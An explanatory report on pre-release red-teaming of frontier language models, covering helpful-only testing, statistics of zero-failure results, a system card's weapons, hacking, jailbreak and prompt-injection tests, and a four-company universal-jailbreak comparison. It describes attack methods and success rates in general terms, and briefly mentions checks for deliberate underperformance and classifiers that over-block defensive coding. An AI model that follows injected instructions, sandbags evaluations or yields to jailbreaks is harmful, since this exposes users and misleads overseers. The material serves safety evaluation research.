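# Safety red-team tests before an AI model's release: jailbreaks, privacy attacks and harmful-capability elicitation

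## What a release gate tests

Before a company releases a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, it usually tests the model's safety. In some of these tests, called red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model. The company uses the results at the release gate, the point at which it decides whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Safeguards are all the measures that limit harmful use: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block the dangerous ones), rules about who gets access, and monitoring of what users do. The company then usually publishes a system card, a document that reports the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for the release.

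A battery of red-team tests can measure three things: what the model can do without safeguards, what the product allows with its safeguards on, and what the model reveals about its training data. The results are largely independent. For example, a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon may still repeat a stranger's phone number from its training data.

### Before and after safeguards

To measure a model's raw ability, testers use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Otherwise, a model that refuses a chemistry question would score zero on it, just like a model that does not know the answer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, calls for testing a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and giving it the best available software tools. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry account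 of current practice, likewise tells developers to check whether a low score reflects limited ability or refusal.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that a model should be tested without its safeguards, even if the company never means to release that version, because somebody may get access to it anyway. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Some companies sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data, and customers can use it to undo refusals. Thieves or insiders may copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the company publishes the weights itself, anyone can remove the safeguards. The model's score before safeguards are added approximates the worst of these cases.

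To learn which harmful requests get through, testers need the deployed product, including its classifiers, because that is what outsiders use. A helpful-only model is unsuitable for this test because it has no refusals. Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI want companies to report both how dangerous a model's abilities are and how well its safeguards work. Both results affect what the company should do. If the model has dangerous abilities but refuses reliably, the company might offer it through a restricted online service, but it should not publish the weights and should spend heavily on guarding them. If the model has no dangerous abilities but refuses unreliably, it may be safe to release today, but the company has learned that its safeguards will not hold when a more capable successor needs them.

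Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no access to helpful-only versions, so they estimated ability from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, mild enough that the models hardly ever refused. They then had a model rewrite these as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier marked as unsafe. On the multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o reached 70–75% accuracy, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests, and the other three with 10–15%. The release decision depends heavily on the limit set for acceptable ability. If the limit is 60%, GPT-4o needs better safeguards before any release, and o1 is fit only for a guarded service. If it is 80%, all four might be released. Bowen and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and with just 39 requests, a compliance rate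 of 10–15% represents four to six answers.

If testers really know that the helpful-only model cannot do harm, that seems to be enough for one release decision, whatever the refusal rate. But Bowen and colleagues argue that tests also have to guide planning for the next model. They concede that a helpful-only version would be worth stealing, and they would restrict access to it. Claims that a model was tested without safeguards also need checking. Their review of company reports found that Meta had described cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails" although the models still refused.

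Separate tests check whether a model leaks its training data. In membership inference, for example, a tester judges from the model's behaviour whether a given text was in that data. Leakage puts at risk the people whose records or writings were used in training. Company frameworks mostly omit this risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks that the main companies track as cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research. A model can clear every threshold in those categories without being tested for leakage.

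### The parts of a gate

A release gate has four parts. A threat model describes who might cause what harm with the model, and how. A test measures something relevant to that harm. A threshold, set in advance, is the level of capability or risk that triggers stronger safeguards or blocks release. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model.

In OpenAI's framework, the threat model for biology and chemistry includes people with only basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. A model reaches the threshold called High if it gives such novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Testers use the term "uplift" for how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm over what other tools allow. The company runs automated tests first and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold. If the results are unclear,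 it can order slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the committee reviews the safeguards and recommends release, more testing or different conditions, and the company's leaders make the final decision. No score determines the outcome by itself, since the framework allows for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

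A higher threshold, Critical, requires safeguards even while the model is still in development. These details may change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, for the first time.

The link between threat model and test is often weak, because no one can safely test the harm itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and the researchers found no significant effect of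 AI on completing its several stages. Whether a release gate detected uplift would therefore depend on which test it used. The Frontier Model Forum also describes cheaper substitutes, such as showing that a new model scores below an older one already judged safe.

Thresholds vary from company to company. Anterola and colleagues compared the wording of cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind's is based on additional expected harm, OpenAI's is based on what the model can do, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's High threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues call the way companies set these levels ad hoc and say that companies gave little justification for them. An announcement that a model stayed below a threshold is hard to interpret without knowing whose threshold it was.

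Gates of this kind date from 2023, when researchers proposed tests for dangerous capabilities and companies wrote the first safety frameworks. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, dates version 1.0 to 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) has since described the principle as "if-then", meaning that the company would bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not get adequate safeguards ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on them.

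### False passes and false fails

A false pass leads the company to release a model that is more dangerous than the gate was meant to allow. The harm falls on the victims of misuse, and the company cannot recall the model if its weights are public. A false fail leads the company to delay an acceptable model or add unnecessary safeguards. The company then loses time and revenue, and users go without a tool or have harmless questions refused.

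How much evidence a gate should require depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the requirement with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating odds on evidence. Let L be the harm from releasing an unsafe model divided by the harm from a needless delay, and let O be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Release makes sense if the test result multiplies those odds by 1/(L × O) or less. A regulator who thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as harmful as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a result that cuts the odds a hundredfold. If the test has to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate, that takes 915 prompts without a failure. Distinguishing a 0.1% rate from one half as large takes 9,204 prompts, and the same comparison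 for a 0.01% rate takes 92,097.

In practice, the evidence often does not establish whether a model's risk is low or high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these results do not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, accepting that they might be unnecessary rather than risk releasing a dangerous model without them. It judged the burden of this approach reasonable so far, but doubted that it would remain so at higher capability levels.

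### What "no failure found" is worth

Suppose testers send a product n dangerous requests and none gets a harmful answer. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For small p, this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is therefore about 1%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

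The rule is an old one in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting no complications in more than 30 patients. The exact version of the calculation also gives a lower bound on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this bound stays at zero when testers find no harmful answers, so such a result is consistent with both a model that never fails and one that fails occasionally.

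Kaur computed how often a model with a known failure rate would come through a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench is a widely used public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that fails on one in a thousand requests will more likely than not pass the whole set. The set is adequate for detecting common failures, and Kaur objects to critics who call such benchmarks worthless. But for rare failures with catastrophic consequences, the number of prompts needed soon exceeds what any test could feasibly include.

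Even these figures assume independent trials. Test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a few templates, and a model that refuses one prompt in a family will probably refuse the others. If each family has 25 prompts and their results have a modest correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample size from 300 prompts to about 88, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

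The bound does not hold against an attacker who adapts. The 1% applies to requests drawn the way the testers drew theirs, and an attacker does not draw at random. He reads the refusal, changes his approach and keeps whatever worked. A test of 300 requests will probably miss a weakness that shows up in one random request out of 10,000, but the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it every time. If he has found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful requests, the failure rate the testers measured is almost useless for predicting how often the model will fail on his requests.

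Testers can adapt too, and good red teams do, but that changes what counts as a trial. Kaur stresses that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run only one trial. With n = 1, the exact upper bound is 95%, which is too high to be reassuring. A second trial requires a different tester who starts afresh without seeing the first tester's notes.

One such campaign can still be strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's made-up example, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so its failure cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If it would instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts those odds by a factor of only 1.5. Developers could measure how often a campaign breaks unsafe models by running it on a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur finds that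 they often build such models but almost never report the rate.

If a red-team test finds no dangerous misuse, the value of that result depends on who did the attacking. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that it counts only if the testers are better than real attackers at finding dangerous uses. Helpful-only models and fine-tuning can give testers that advantage as long as nobody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart find it plausible that testers can beat amateurs, but much less plausible that they can beat a well-funded state. Skill and effort also affect elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and a better method can raise the same model's score long after release. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" and commits to reassessing as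 techniques improve. If a model's weights are already public, reassessment comes too late to limit who has the model.

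## The tests run on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose classifiers block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits in those two fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. A review on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, ranks Fable 5.1 as the most capable public model at its release "by a healthy margin".

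Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, on three versions of the model. Testers mostly used a helpful-only version to test for weapons development and political influence campaigns. They used the finished model, with its refusal training but without the classifiers, to test hacking ability and for most tests of how the model handles harmful requests. They used Fable 5.1 with its classifiers on to test jailbreaks and attacks on AI agents.

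The card's labels can be misleading. Its introduction describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards", although the finished model refused about 90% of malicious coding requests in one test. Bowen and colleagues had criticised Meta for a similar description. Anthropic begins the findings on catastrophic risks by saying that all the tests in that section used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but explains two pages later that several of the weapons scores come from an earlier helpful-only version. Even that version refused or did badly on a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

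### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for these weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if a well-funded team working on a new kind of weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

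In the expert red-teaming, specialists in weapons defence, virology and biosecurity used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios and then scored its uplift from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 1 means it helped as much as a junior specialist would, 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and 3 means using it was like consulting a knowledgeable specialist. A score of 4 means it gave rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could offer, and it is the only score that resembles the description of CB-2.

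The biology experts gave the model a median score of 2. Two chemistry experts found it as helpful as a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a 0. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet rated a model at the world-leading level. The biologists who had also tested Mythos 5, the previous model in the series, rated the new model the same or lower.

The chemists' scores cover most of the scale, so a different panel might have produced a different result. The chemists may have had different standards, or some may have been better at getting help from the model. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone, even for researchers who know such systems well. To the extent that skill explains the 0, that score reflects the tester's ability as well as the model's.

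Another exercise matched the definition of CB-2 more closely, because it compared specialists with other biologists. Five teams, each pairing PhD-level biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two teams included plant-disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored marginally higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

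Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise, although the specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems. That result is evidence against the view that the model cannot replace scarce experts, but it is weak evidence because there were only five teams and Anthropic describes no comparison team that worked without the model. In a separate exercise, the company's own science fellows tried to plan a new or enhanced biological agent. The model contributed a lot to the design work, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows needed their own training to ask it useful questions.

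The automated biology tests each have a mark above which Anthropic considers the result notable:

| Automated test | Threshold it informs | Mark | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | CB-1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | CB-1 | 0.221, the expert average | 0.58 |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | CB-1 | 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
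| RNA sequence modelling and design | CB-2 | 75th percentile of human participants | Above the mark |
| AAV capsid packaging prediction | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above the mark |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software for the Virology Capabilities Test. On the old version, Claude Opus 5, another recent model, scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version, Opus 5 scores 0.55 and Mythos 5 scores 0.59, so the ranking reversed although neither model had changed. A score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 therefore shows little more than that the model is near the mark.

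The low score on the screening test is not very reassuring either. Its automatic grading can reject answers that might be valid and accept others that would not work biologically. Anthropic plans to stop using the test because it increasingly doubts that the results are a good measure of biological viability.

### From scores to thresholds

Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. In the card's summary, it judges that the model has the capability. The detailed discussion is less certain. There, Anthropic concludes that the results support the view that the model "may cross" the threshold, and it finds it hard to be fully confident about any model. It took the cautious view, as it had for earlier models. The required protections include real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. With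 these in place, Anthropic considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible".

Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, with "some uncertainty", even though the model passed both automated tests for that threshold. Anthropic regards the abilities these tests measure as necessary but not sufficient for developing a new weapon. A low score would therefore have been good evidence that the model was below CB-2, but a high score doesn't show that it has reached the threshold. Once a model passes both tests, the decision depends on what experts observed when they worked with it.

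Anthropic bases its decision on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that the reviewers considered new. It built on weak questions instead of challenging them, and reassured users about obstacles until pressed. It occasionally misrepresented the findings of scientific papers. It gave overconfident estimates and drew up laboratory plans that ignored limits on space or staff. Better prompts and tools reduced some of these problems, but the gaps in knowledge and the lack of new ideas remained "even with persistent effort".

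Much of this evidence comes from the helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses are somewhat worse than the finished model's. The red-teamers may therefore have seen a less able assistant than the one vetted customers received. Anthropic says that similar weaknesses are easy to find in Mythos 5.1 itself, and that the difference between the versions lowers its confidence only modestly. It also looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, and found few. It kept the extra restrictions on advanced biology that it had introduced with Mythos 5, so the model would still have more than the standard CB-1 protections if Anthropic were wrong about CB-2.

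In November, Anthropic replaced both products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with one underlying model and stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who regularly reviews system cards, then criticised how the company judges whether its models cross thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he calls these judgements "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic collects data, finds that the new model scores somewhat higher than the last, and then decides whether that is enough to cross a threshold. He asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2.

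Mowshowitz agrees with the CB-2 decision and thinks most such decisions turn out well. He worries that if each release is only slightly better than the last, somebody may eventually find a way around a future model's remaining weaknesses, and he doubts this method would reveal the change in advance.

The results he quotes from the 5.2 card show why the trend is hard to interpret. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model, and in the other, 14 of 16 said so. Yet feasibility stayed low, with no report scoring above 3 out of 10, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. These figures don't indicate whether time saved or feasibility should count for more.

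Anthropic has reasons not to let a test score decide whether a model has reached CB-2. Its automated tests are short and carefully chosen to bring out particular skills, and they may miss both the general gains that make research faster and the difficulties of using a model in a real laboratory. The screening test score, for example, would make a poor trigger. But Mowshowitz's objection does not depend on automated tests. Anthropic could announce in advance how many experts would have to give a 4, or how well generalist teams would have to do against specialists, since it already collects both kinds of evidence. A published rule would also help readers follow the threshold itself, which Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among recent changes to the company's policy.

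A number would not end every dispute, but it would at least give the two sides a quantity they can try to measure. When assessing automated AI research, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, and it found none when it released Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz rejects the same decision for 5.2, citing an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up the company's research about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times.

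### Hacking ability and the classifiers

Anthropic uses two tiers for cyberattacks. Tier 1 models give meaningful technical help with known methods but need people to complete a large operation. Tier 2 models run whole operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but warned that it was getting closer to Tier 2. The company had seen the model complete more tasks autonomously but not develop a new offensive capability. Like CB-2, the tiers are defined in words, without scores.

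The capability tests used Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off. In one, the model received crashes that an older Claude model had found in Firefox 147 and had to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5. A real attack would have been harder, because the test program lacked the browser's process sandbox and other defences, and Mozilla had already fixed the bugs in the next version. Because Mythos 5.1 failed only five trials, the test can measure little further improvement in later models.

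Another test, based on Google's OSS-Fuzz project, gave the model fully patched open-source programs and no hints about where a flaw might be. Mythos 5.1 took control of how the program runs, which earns the top grade, on 17 targets. Mythos 5 did so on 13 and Opus 5 on 4. All three found some flaw in roughly 80% of trials, so Mythos 5.1 improved at exploiting flaws rather than finding them. It also outperformed Opus 5 on two public exploit-writing benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

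These scores do not describe what ordinary users get. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, most versions of the product have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Because the classifiers fired consistently during the hacking tests, Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, and reports no separate hacking scores for it. This reasoning is sound only if the classifiers also fire when real attackers try to avoid them.

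The classifiers work in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on every request and sends anything that looks related to hacking to a second AI system, which helps decide whether to block it. On a set of harmful examples from all the categories Anthropic wants to stop, the share they caught reached the top of the scale, though the examples were fixed in advance. The classifiers also blocked much less defensive programming than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic accepts wrongly blocking some work in exchange for a wider safety margin.

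### Attempts to break Fable 5.1's safeguards

Anthropic tested the safeguards against an automated attacker that adapts, using a helpful-only language model that acts as a human red-teamer would. The attacker can call the target model up to 400 times per session, and it learns when the safeguards have blocked a request, so it can try a different approach. Its goal is to carry out complete attacks in an isolated test environment, and a program checks whether each attack worked. This avoids a common problem in jailbreak tests, where graders count a useless answer as harmful because it looks dangerous. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

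Trajectory Labs, an outside contractor, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers tried to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. They got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks.

Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and accepted none of the 11 as a failure of its safeguards. One involved finding and fixing a vulnerability, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, Fable 5.1 answered only requests that were permissible in themselves, and it was never given the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained one, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

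There were therefore no breaks if a break means that Fable 5.1 violated its policy, but four if it means that Fable 5.1 contributed to a working attack. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, which would mean that it gave no uplift. That is plausible for old, well-documented vulnerabilities, but Anthropic reports no run in which the testers tried the same tasks with the weaker model alone.

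A second contractor, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 automated and manual prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. If those prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.04%, but the card does not give the number of separate approaches. By Kaur's counting method, Trajectory Labs' 6,500 requests are closer to a few long trials than to thousands of short ones.

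The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 with an automated attacker trained on a range of red-teaming strategies, including some from the company's public competitions. The attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. It extracted useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes in 100 attempts puts the upper bound on the success rate at about 3% for similar harmful questions and an attacker of this strength. In a separate test on 24 programs with known flaws, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify vulnerabilities, which the policy permits, but not to produce a working exploit.

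Anthropic concludes from all this that jailbreaking Fable 5.1 is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and that nobody has found a jailbreak in the highest class of its severity scale. Anthropic does not report how often the same testers break a model known to be unsafe. Kaur found that developers almost never report this rate.

These attacks all appear in the chapter on hacking. Anthropic kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, and the biology chapter reports no comparable attempt to break them. But the argument for releasing a model at CB-1 relies on those safeguards, because Anthropic assumes the model could give dangerous help without them.

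### Harmful requests and agents

The broader tests cover everyday misuse as well as catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave the model harmful prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the production classifiers off. On the API, which developers use to build their own products, 94.67% of the answers were harmless, compared with 99.53% on the company's own site, claude.ai. The difference comes from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the site gives the model before each conversation.

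The model's API score was the lowest among the five recent models Anthropic compares. Most of the gap with Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs. The model often refused the request but then offered practical details close to what the user had asked for, as harm reduction. Anthropic graded such answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use.

Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless prompts on the API, and Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of them. Fable 5 still gave harmless answers to 96.94% of the harmful prompts, so the small drop in refusals doesn't fully explain the new model's lower score on those prompts.

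Fable 5.1 had more trouble in longer conversations, in which another Claude model played a user who gradually steered towards something harmful. On suicide and self-harm, it behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations on the API and 94% on claude.ai, with margins of error of 14 and 7 percentage points. On child safety, the figures were 84% and 100%. On the API, it did worse than Mythos 5 in conversations about biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes agreed to something it had earlier refused.

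Developers who use the API do not automatically get the protection of claude.ai's instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to write their own. The production classifiers add further protection, but they were off in these tests. Anthropic sets no pass mark for these scores and interprets them by comparing them with earlier models' scores. Readers can therefore tell that the model got slightly worse on some topics, but not how large a decline would have delayed the release.

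In other tests, the model had tools and acted as an agent. In Claude Code, the company's programming product, it refused 90.3% of malicious requests and completed 98.4% of permitted ones. When it could operate a computer directly, it refused 85.71% of harmful tasks, compared with 93.75% for Opus 5.

The results on influence campaigns were harder to interpret. The helpful-only model ran simulated social-media campaigns lasting several weeks, one to discourage voters and one to inflame divisions within a country. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26.0 for Opus 5's helpful-only version. Mythos 5.1's scores fell in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2 for harmful manipulation, meaning a model that can run a deceptive campaign from beginning to end with less than 10% human oversight.

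Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive. The scores were so close to the maximum that the test could no longer separate models near the threshold, and Claude simulated the people being persuaded. Real people might not trust the model, or might not keep a changed belief. The finished model, which had refusal training, declined to run the campaigns.

These are reasonable objections to the test, but the company handled doubt differently here than in biology. When it could not tell whether the model had reached CB-1, it assumed that it had, but it left open whether the model had reached Tier 2 for manipulation while it improved its safeguards and worked on a better test. The far greater harm at stake in biology could justify the difference, but the company does not make that argument in the chapter on manipulation.

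### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker targets an agent's user by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows it as if the user had given it. An agent that can read private messages might then forward them to the attacker. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in the form the public uses, with flagged requests handed over to an older model.

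Gray Swan worked with government institutes and AI companies to build a benchmark of 1,804 attacks from public competitions, covering 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others.

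Those attacks were fixed in advance. Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give "a false sense of security", and it also reports results against Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attacker. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained Shade on the same scenarios in which Shade later attacked Fable 5.1, making 200 attempts at each. The table shows results without and with probes, which are additional detectors for injected instructions. For browser use, the last column shows results for the product's "auto mode", which adds a second check on the agent's actions.

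| Attack on Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios broken, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade, coding | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Shade, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Prepared attacks, browser use | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |

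The same product thus appears to resist nearly all attacks or to fail often, depending on the attacker. Against the stronger Shade, the probes stopped most individual attempts, but an attacker with 200 tries still succeeded in 36 of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because real attackers do not know the exact setting in advance and risk discovery with each attempt. The zero for browser use is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacks were developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to Fable 5.1.

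The coding results also show that the hacking classifier, a safeguard against malicious users, can expose ordinary users to a model that is easier to hijack. The classifier often mistook these coding sessions for risky work and handed them to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through it, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Anthropic is working on how the classifiers interact.

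The requests that Fable 5.1 answered may have contained easier attacks, because the classifier did not choose at random which requests to hand over. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1 itself is immune. To compare the two models fairly, testers would have to send both the same requests with the handover disabled.

### No tests for leaked training data

Anthropic trained the model on public web pages, synthetic text, and public and private datasets. People whose writing or records are in this data might want to know whether the model can reveal them. The card's table of contents lists no tests for membership inference, model inversion or memorisation, and there are none in its chapters on weapons, hacking, harmful requests and agents.

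The prompt injection tests cover the theft of private data that an agent reads while doing a task, but not data that the model absorbed in training. The biology chapter comes closest to addressing memorized training data, because it matters there whether the model has seen the test questions before. Dyno Therapeutics, which supplied the RNA and AAV tests, used unpublished sequences so that the model could not have learned the answers in training.

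The card shows how Fable 5.1 responds to 16 kinds of harmful request, but outsiders can't tell from those results how often the model would repeat a private record. Anthropic may have run privacy tests without publishing them.

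## One jailbreak test applied to four companies' models

A system card usually compares a model with its own predecessors, so it can show that a company's safeguards have improved but not how they rank against a competitor's. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to make that comparison. In July 2026, FAR.AI attempted one by running the same attacks against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' own APIs, with safeguards on. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks against Gemini and Grok and none against the other two.

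### How FAR.AI ran the test

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim. Without any jailbreak, the models refused nearly every request, though Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer to 15 requests at least once in ten tries.

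FAR.AI built its attacks by combining 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, software picked 1,000 at random and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. None of the attacks adapted to the model's answers. To save money, the testers tried each attack on eight requests per area, then on 24, and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half at either stage. They ran only the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in one area.

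| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. The expert mostly succeeded in the same areas as the random search, so a company could use random search to find its model's weakest areas cheaply, without an expert.

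Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore overstates one result when it says that a $58 attack got harmful information from the model "across every domain we tested".

An answer counted as a success only if three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, agreed. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. They missed a third in biology and 11% in cyberattacks. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% mark. The graders can't always miss that many, because ten biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 still counted as universal. Still, the zeros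 in biology are less certain than those for cyberattacks.

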